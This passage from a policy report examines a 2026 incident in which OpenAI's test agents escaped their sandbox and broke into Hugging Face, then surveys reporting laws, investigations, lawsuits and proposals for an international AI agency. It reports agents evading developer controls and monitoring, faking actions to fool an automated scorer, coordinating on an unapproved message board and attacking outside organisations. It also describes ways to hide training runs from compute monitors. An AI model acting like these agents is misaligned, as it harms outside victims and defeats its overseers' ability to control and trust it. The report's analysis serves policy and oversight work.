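2. A catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm.
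3. A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below the catastrophic level, so only the deception category could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the incident against each of that category's three parts and found all three uncertain.

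It was unclear at first whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to pass the test. The evidence for deception grew in August, when outside investigators found faked actions in about 7% of the agent records they examined. The faked actions were small trials in which agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer they expected to read the records.

It is also debatable whether the test was designed to elicit this behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled setting, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

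The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model increases what it could do, and that this break-in fell far short of mass injury. But OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which a lawyer could cite as evidence of increased risk.

The company has to make these judgments before anyone has investigated properly. Under California's law, it has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so if it discovered this one on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. The investigators' findings about faked records did not appear until 26 August. A reporting law is supposed to produce this kind of information, but the state needed it first to know whether the law applied.

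On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told state legislators that the incident had not met the threshold. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, he acknowledged that the state's information came from voluntary disclosure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the office had received any reports through its new portal. Snow answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information.

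The office later defended the narrow threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to leave out ordinary break-ins, since reports about stolen passwords could overwhelm a small office, but a weak reason to leave out this incident. Snow himself had told the legislators that the recent incidents were different because they had no attacker and no human had directed them. He also said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

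The threshold is partly the result of an earlier compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill at the time, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen the law that replaced it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

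European law came closer to requiring a report. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and explains that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never offered in Europe, and it is unclear how far the duty covers a developer's internal research.

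### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to investigate. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company in July and August. They reviewed about 1,300 agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and talked to nine researchers in some depth.

Accounts differ on the period the investigators could study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, give it as 7 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Even the longer period began a month after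 OpenAI's staff first saw the message board and ended six days before the alarm that led them to Hugging Face.

The questions were narrower still. On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI added

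Redwood Research's version of the report lists what the agreement left out. The investigators could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and repairs. They also could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. So the most detailed outside account of the incident does not cover why staff let the test continue in June or why the company restarted it in July.

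The investigation was useful within these limits. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, but the investigators concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, so that agents could make cheating look legitimate. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The investigators disclosed several weaknesses in their investigation. They could not run the research model themselves, and there was so much text that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR said the report notes any redaction important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected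 some of its judgment calls in drafting. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have had to worry about being invited back.

### Who stepped in afterwards

The European Commission was the only body that could respond under a law written for AI. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The unit in charge had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

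In the United States, several bodies responded using powers granted for other purposes. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and the attorneys general of several states. The Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the subcommittee relies on Congress's general power to investigate. Mission Local found that demands by members of Congress for records had achieved little by September.

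State attorneys general moved faster. Alabama's announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). According to Forkast, the attorneys general of Iowa and 15 other states sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve its records on unreleased models, safety policies and testing, and warned that courts could punish it for destroying them. These officials are not AI specialists, and they sometimes get details wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack.

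California went furthest: its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls. The state wants a court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

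California's AI law could not make OpenAI file a report, but California could sue the company under the state's general business law. The attorneys general can also use subpoenas to pursue the questions that METR could not. This authority, though, works slowly and only after harm has occurred. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and none of these officials could have warned Hugging Face while it was happening.

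### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Meta disclosed that its AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Snow told the California legislators that in all these cases the companies were training or testing the AI systems internally, and that the harm had reached businesses that did not know it was happening.

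Another case came out through the press when Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May, in which agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI then filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the report but would not say when it had arrived. The timing matters because the law requires companies to report without undue delay.

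Hugging Face is an unusual victim because it is an AI company with its own security team, AI tools for detecting intruders and the machines to run a large model. An abandoned wiki has none of these, and a small business or a school might have little more. If developers have to rely on victims to notice incidents, the public will mostly hear about those at well-defended targets. So a developer that has disclosed nothing may still have had incidents that nobody noticed.

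### Rogue agents or a careless company?

Nguyen and colleagues object to the phrase "rogue agents". They argue that a model's output results from people's decisions, and that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved are making the company's defence for it. They count 64 days between the first warning on 26 May and the shutdown of the last model on 29 July, and say that OpenAI's staff saw a problem several times in that period and let the work continue. Bonta made a similar argument when he announced his suit, blaming a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

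OpenAI replies that the agents did do something new. It says they worked around technical controls, cooperated through unapproved channels, and took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta suggest that carelessness at OpenAI is not the whole explanation.

The critics have the better argument about responsibility. A company can be at fault for harm it did not intend, and similar incidents at several companies may only mean that they ran similar risks. Nguyen and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the incident as a conventional failure of safeguards. A company that strengthens its safeguards without learning why its agents began to cooperate and fake records may not know what to look for next time.

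The House of Lords Library distinguishes active from passive loss of control, and the incident had elements of both. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls, but staff could still have stopped the test on 27 June and decided that they did not need to.

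## What kinds of international AI agency have been proposed?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 22 political leaders asked United Nations members to consider creating an international institution for AI. The idea was already three years old. People often call it "an IAEA for AI", but they have used that phrase for bodies that would assess the science, certify that countries regulate AI properly, inspect developers, or build AI jointly.

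### How the idea began

On 22 May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need "something like an IAEA". They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. Companies would start by voluntarily following rules that such an agency might one day impose, and individual countries would then adopt them. Companies and some governments have since taken small steps in this direction, but nobody has created the agency.

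António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said on 12 June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He added that only member states could create one.

In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues) separated the tasks that an international AI agency might combine. It described four possible bodies and the main difficulties of each.

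| Proposed body | Its work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Builds expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Little settled research, and political interference |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Sets standards, helps countries apply them and perhaps checks that they do | Technology changes faster than standards, and important countries may stay out |
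| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develops advanced AI as a public-private partnership and spreads access to it | Spreading access may also spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Gives safety researchers large computers and access to advanced models | It may draw researchers away from the developers, who may not share their models |

Of the proposed bodies, governments have created only a version of the expert commission. In September 2024 a UN advisory body of 39 experts recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, but no agency. It thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

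The General Assembly took the advice in 2025. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*, the panel presents its annual reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A government gives up little by joining a body like this, but the panel cannot help a government that suspects another of hiding something.

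### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, August 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would check countries and leave companies to national regulators. States would agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, and each government would apply them to its own developers. The organization would audit whether governments were doing so and certify those that were.

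One proposed organisation could not impose penalties itself. Its members would instead pass laws against importing goods from uncertified countries if the supply chain involved AI, and might also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, compares this with existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) places it at one end of a range, with an agency that monitors companies and data centres directly at the other.

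Certification would not require foreign inspectors to enter a company's laboratory, which is the most sensitive kind of access. A few countries with large markets could also start without waiting for everyone else. But a certificate would be worth little if the national regulator learned only what companies chose to disclose, as the Californian office did after the Hugging Face break-in. The trade penalty would also be painful to use. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse American products made with AI, which would soon be a large share of what America sells.

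### Inspecting developers

Belfield's proposal is the most detailed version of an IAEA for AI. His paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, describes four institutions: national regulation of frontier developers, an International AI Agency, an agreement on advanced chips, and a joint project to build AI. National regulation would come first. A company would have to notify its government before any training run above about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, and might later need approval.

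The agency would set common standards, check that countries and companies kept to them, and spread access to AI and its benefits. The IAEA similarly promotes nuclear energy and checks how countries use it. For a poorer country with no frontier developer, access would probably be the main reason to join.

Belfield expects the agency to grow out of work that governments were already doing. Government institutes would test new models, share their methods and results through an international network, and turn the best methods into standards at the regular AI summits. He suggests giving the summits a permanent secretariat, which would check between meetings whether companies had kept their promises. At first the agency would only compare what companies had published with the law and the findings of outside testers. Later it would monitor data centres remotely, and after that it would send inspectors.

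One way to monitor chips remotely is to send mathematical puzzles to a random selection of them. A late answer may mean that a chip is busy with an unreported training run. The monitor can tell that the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the company's secrets. Inspectors would visit only the largest data centres, where they might check a random sample of chips for tampering.

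The chip agreement is meant to deal with companies or countries that might still refuse to cooperate. Its members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Chips become uncompetitive within a few years at most, so a country could not escape the restriction by stockpiling them. Belfield thinks a register of chip owners could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

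The register would need some way to find chips that had gone missing. A trusted computer can send a chip a coded message and time the reply. The owner could report a false address but could not make the reply travel faster than light. If a chip registered in Frankfurt were really in Beijing, its reply to a computer in Frankfurt would take at least 50 milliseconds, while a reply from inside the city could arrive in one or two.

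This scheme depends on assumptions that look weaker than they did in 2024. Belfield expected American controls on chip exports to last because both parties supported them, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China. If Washington uses chips as a bargaining tool, it will struggle to reserve them for countries that pass inspection. Belfield also concedes that his case would be much weaker if developers learned to train leading models with far less computing power, or across many scattered sites.

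He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the general hostility between the two countries, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. An agency without China could reassure its members about one another, but it would have no right to inspect the strongest developers outside the United States.

Some of the early steps have happened. The network of government institutes exists, though it has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The summits have done less well at producing standards. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, as VOV World reported.

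*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty that would rely on the same network. Any training above a set amount of computing power would require audits of the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. The government institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would avoid the years it takes to found and staff an agency, but the institutes would need legal powers that most of them lack.

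### Building AI together

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single organisation with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI worldwide. Inspectors would have less to do because there would be only one project to inspect. Member states would enforce a moratorium on all other such development, while leaving narrower systems alone. They would support the consortium collectively and share its benefits. The paper does not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible or describe a first step towards one.

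Belfield proposes a more modest joint project. The United States, its allies and their companies would begin with a pilot, increase investment if it worked, and gradually bring in the remaining commercial projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Cost gives companies one reason to join, since Belfield estimates that a leading training run in 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars in accumulated investment and as much electricity as a city of a million people. An agency that only checks others would cost much less, as the IAEA does.

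Belfield argues that a shared project would be more legitimate and secure, and harder to misuse, than one run by a single company or country. It would also end the race between its members. But it would still need an outside monitor, because otherwise its funders would be judging whether the result was safe. The 1946 plan for an international authority to run the dangerous nuclear plants failed when neither side would give up its advantage first. A country that leads in AI would face the same choice.

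### The appeals of 2026

The leaders who took up the idea in September 2026 asked for much less than these designs propose. Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched their appeal on 21 September. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

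*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call does not require anyone to create the institution, and its signatories did not specify the thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate all of this.

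The institution in the text would also be weaker than the one OpenAI's founders described. It would bring governments together when a model became dangerous, but the signatories did not propose letting it inspect the developer or restrict the model. Støre compared it with the IAEA, according to Anews. Stubb preferred an IAEA-like body within the UN, but DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that he told Politico the options should stay open so that nobody rejected the body merely for being under the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20, smaller groups of large economies, would take up the proposal because they are more focused.

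About 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower and more practical proposal in an open letter published on 13 October. The signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were worried about models that can carry out cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing such models and to keep a register, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Developers would at first keep frontier models on machines with no connection to outside networks, under independent oversight.

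A register would have helped in July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were separately investigating the same break-in. But it would work only if companies had to report to it, and the signatories could not make them. They did say that voluntary commitments were not enough. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes their admission that some of the incidents came from "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents mostly show engineering failures. Even if he is right, a containment standard is a reasonable response.

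On 9 November, companies signed as well. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Two weeks later Emmanuel Macron, the French president, counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

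The signatories of the Paris Call promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of evaluation results that are safe to share, and better early warning of serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers will let qualified independent experts test their models and will build in ways to shut them down. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. The signatories' only commitment on an international body was to study a mechanism for cooperation.

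None of this is law. The French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The strongest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so its force depends on what each national authority has done. In the European Union, the AI Act already binds developers, but the United States, where Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based, has no binding federal standards to comply with. An American regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would again be using authority granted for another purpose.

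The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian government's copy of the same sentence omits it. The difference matters because an agency could do little more than collect promises without verification, though the omission may only be a drafting slip.

Guterres made his own appeal on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him asking states to develop a framework within the next year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, the call at the close of the summit was only for states to "begin discussions". Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*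 reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

Macron told the same summit that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets. This is close to the penalty Trager and colleagues had in mind, and it is the only idea from the 2026 appeals that could hurt a company that ignored them. It would need legislation in each market, and no signatory has promised any.

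### The objections

The United States has opposed global governance of AI since Trump returned to office. It refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, and Vice President JD Vance explained that international rules should foster AI technology and not strangle it. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States also voted against the appointment of the UN scientific panel, although the panel has no regulatory authority. Just before the Norwegian–Finnish appeal, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry.

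The administration does talk to other governments about the danger. On 20 September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they pledged further talks on safety. In an emergency, a channel between the two countries that matter most might be more useful than an agency that includes neither, but it would not let either country check what the other said.

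Senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, part of the industry that Trump wants to protect, signed a statement asking Washington to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Chris Olah among the signatories. But a company cannot sign on its government's behalf. In September, American officials reportedly told the two companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, and they could do the same with an international agency.

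In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely home. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with poorer countries. The proposal was mostly about cooperation, common rules and access to technology, and included no inspectors who could enter a Chinese laboratory. China might therefore accept the part of Belfield's agency that spreads benefits, but it has strong reason to reject the part that withholds chips, since the United States has already restricted its access to them.

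Li's warning reflects a wider fear that an agency would keep today's leaders permanently ahead. For companies, this suspicion goes back to OpenAI's appeal in 2023, because a leading firm benefits if later rivals must pass inspections it helped design. Supporters answer that a high compute threshold spares small firms. Belfield expects his rules to affect only five to ten of the largest companies, for whom compliance would cost a small fraction of what training does. The threshold would still apply to a start-up that was about to catch up with them.

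Among countries, the problem is access to chips. Belfield admits that critics could call his agreement unfair because it would allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others, and he expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. He replies that export controls already divide countries this way, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way to qualify. The Emirates signed the September appeal, which asks for oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. An agency that could offer access as well as refuse it would have a better chance of keeping such countries in.

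Others object that an agency is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues that what people are losing is control of the companies, and that negotiating a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

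Spielkamp is right that enforcement should not wait for a treaty. Virkkunen's claim is harder to accept, because the Act gives European officials little power over models used only internally, like the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

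## Does the nuclear model fit AI?

Most designs for an international AI agency borrow from the IAEA, so their prospects depend partly on how closely AI resembles nuclear material. The resemblance is strongest during training, which takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that an inspector could visit. It mostly disappears when training ends, because the finished model is a computer file that people can copy.

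Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it offers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry between states, provides cautionary examples such as the failed Baruch Plan, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of the literature, but an inspectorate also needs something to measure and the right to measure it.

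### Six points of comparison

| | Nuclear safeguards | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips and training operations, as a rough guide to what a model can do |
| Whom they watch | States, which answer for the plants on their territory | A few companies, most of them in two countries |
| What they need to know | How to measure material | How to judge a model's abilities, if counting is not enough |
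| How fast the activity changes | The amounts that matter have stayed the same for decades | New abilities appear every 6 to 24 months |
| What members gain | Civilian nuclear technology and reassurance about neighbours | Perhaps chips, access to models and reassurance about rivals |
| Who responds to a violation | The Security Council or individual governments | Nobody yet |

The difference between monitoring states and monitoring companies is smaller than it looks, because a treaty between governments can cover both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private chemical plants under such a treaty, and an AI treaty could work the same way. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recommends a new body modelled on the OPCW, especially on how the OPCW deals with industry.

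They also studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Under treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Thirty American inspectors, for example, spent thirteen years living beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Treaties among many states relied on an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time, roughly ten times as often as two-party treaties did. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, they might therefore not need an agency, but everyone else would have to trust what the two governments reported.

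Members of an AI agency might gain less than members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did. A country that wanted reactors in 1970 needed help from the few that could build them. Belfield proposes offering members access to advanced chips, which matters most to countries that want to train or run very large models. Other countries can download a model. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that ran on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading ones. Withholding chips would therefore deny a country perhaps the last year of progress.

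Countries may also worry about having little say in an AI agency's decisions. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay based on 128 arms control agreements, concludes that the power to monitor and the burden of complying have grown together, while members' power to contest decisions has lagged behind. It warns that an AI agency could leave poorer countries with the burden of complying but no authority.

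The nuclear system is weakest at responding to violations, and a similar system for AI could be even weaker there. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage wrote in June 2025 that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet the country was being bombed. He likes the idea of an AI agency and thinks it could give rivals confidence that everyone was taking basic precautions. But it could not decide what to do about a country that refused to follow the rules.

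He also doubts there would be time to decide. The 2015 deal with Iran left about a year for negotiation in a crisis. With AI, some dangerous changes might take hours or minutes. For example, a company could switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an unexplained jump in computing automatically trigger an inspection, so that inspections wouldn't depend on states that are reluctant to accuse a great power's friends. A veto could still block the punishment. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes that AI rules include some way to stop powerful actors from shielding themselves. That would be harder than in the nuclear case because the United States and China would be protecting their own companies, whereas the permanent members mostly protected other countries.

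### Twenty-four tools, one at a time

Krawec examined 24 of the tools the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a country, whereas arguments about an "IAEA for AI" usually treat the agency as a whole. She grouped the tools by whether the information comes from the state, from the agency's own work in the field, or from elsewhere. For each tool, she looked for one counterpart in model development and another in computing hardware. She then judged four kinds of feasibility: how complex the technology would be, whether one party could act alone, who would be willing and able to do it, and whether it would take a year or decades.

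She discusses three of the tools at length. The most feasible is the agency's database of public information. An AI version would collect model releases, research papers, leaks, patents and shipping records for chips, and label them by company, country and model. A well-funded research group could build it without permission. It would miss whatever nobody had published, though the press did discover the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over.

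Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Some states send the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI developers similarly publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Developers could also report incidents, misuse and detailed results from people who tried to make the model misbehave. But a company chooses what to volunteer, as Anthropic did with its public risk report.

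The least feasible of the three is the closest to traditional safeguards. An AI data centre could confidentially submit a list of its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, just as nuclear plants list their material. Counting the equipment would be easy, but no international body has the power to demand the list. In these three cases, feasibility depends more on who has to consent than on technical difficulty.

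Other tools fail for physical reasons. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation and leave particles behind, but chips do neither, and a building looks the same whether someone trained a dangerous model there or a harmless one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) looked for substitutes and rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips. The table combines some of those ratings with Krawec's.

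| IAEA tool | Nearest AI counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Public database on models and chips | Possible within a year |
| Voluntary reports | Fuller system cards and incident reports | Depends on the companies |
| Inventory of material | List of hardware in each data centre | Needs an authority that can demand it |
| Inspection visits | Visits to data centres | Possible now, with the owner's consent or a law |
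| Environmental samples | Measurements of electricity and heat | Possible now, but they don't show what the chips are computing |
| Seals and cameras | Counters inside chips that reveal tampering | Years of research |
| Radiation measurements | None | None |

AI chips lack a counter designed for governance. Cloud companies already record chip use for billing, and software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when operators weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who were. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but engineers designed its counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify them. Ansari thinks a governance counter wouldn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as tampering left evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal.

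### Counting a training run

Laws in California and Europe set their thresholds in operations, but an inspector would find chips. To convert one into the other, suppose that a chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, or a million billion. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the chip performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in that time. The number of chips is then:

Chips needed = operations in the training run ÷ operations per chip in the period

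A run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, takes about 39,000 chips for a month. A run of 10²⁵, the European one, takes about 3,900.

The speed is an assumption. Nvidia's widely used B200 chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and a B200 would match the assumed speed at 40% of its peak. The older H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵, so at 40% it would take about 96,000 of them to finish the larger run in a month. Inspectors would therefore need to know the type of every chip as well as how many there are.

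They would also need to know how long the chips had been running, because 3,200 chips could finish the 10²⁶ run in a year. Electricity use gives a rough check. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 39,000 of them draw nearly 80 megawatts, which a grid operator would notice. The 3,900 chips in the European example draw about 8 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres do. Europe's lower threshold covers more models but is harder to check from outside.

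Inspectors could also adapt the material balance that the IAEA uses at nuclear plants. They would work out how many operations a data centre could have performed and subtract the work its owner declared. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations a month. If the records are accurate to within 5%, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations could go undetected, enough to train a model above the European threshold. The plutonium plant at Rokkasho has the same problem, because the amount that can go missing unnoticed grows with the amount it handles.

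A developer could also hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that someone could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Cloud companies would struggle to spot this if they didn't share records.

### What the count misses

Even an accurate count of training operations becomes a worse guide to danger every year, because the same ability takes less and less computing. If better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and soon after with fewer than the European threshold of 10²⁵. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but developers are also using more computing, so a fixed threshold covers more models. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier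 AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A small office could not examine that many closely, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a compute threshold to trigger a worldwide pause in training. It suggests that an expert panel revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing than before. Because tests of ability are imprecise, the panel would need a wide safety margin, which would catch more harmless models.

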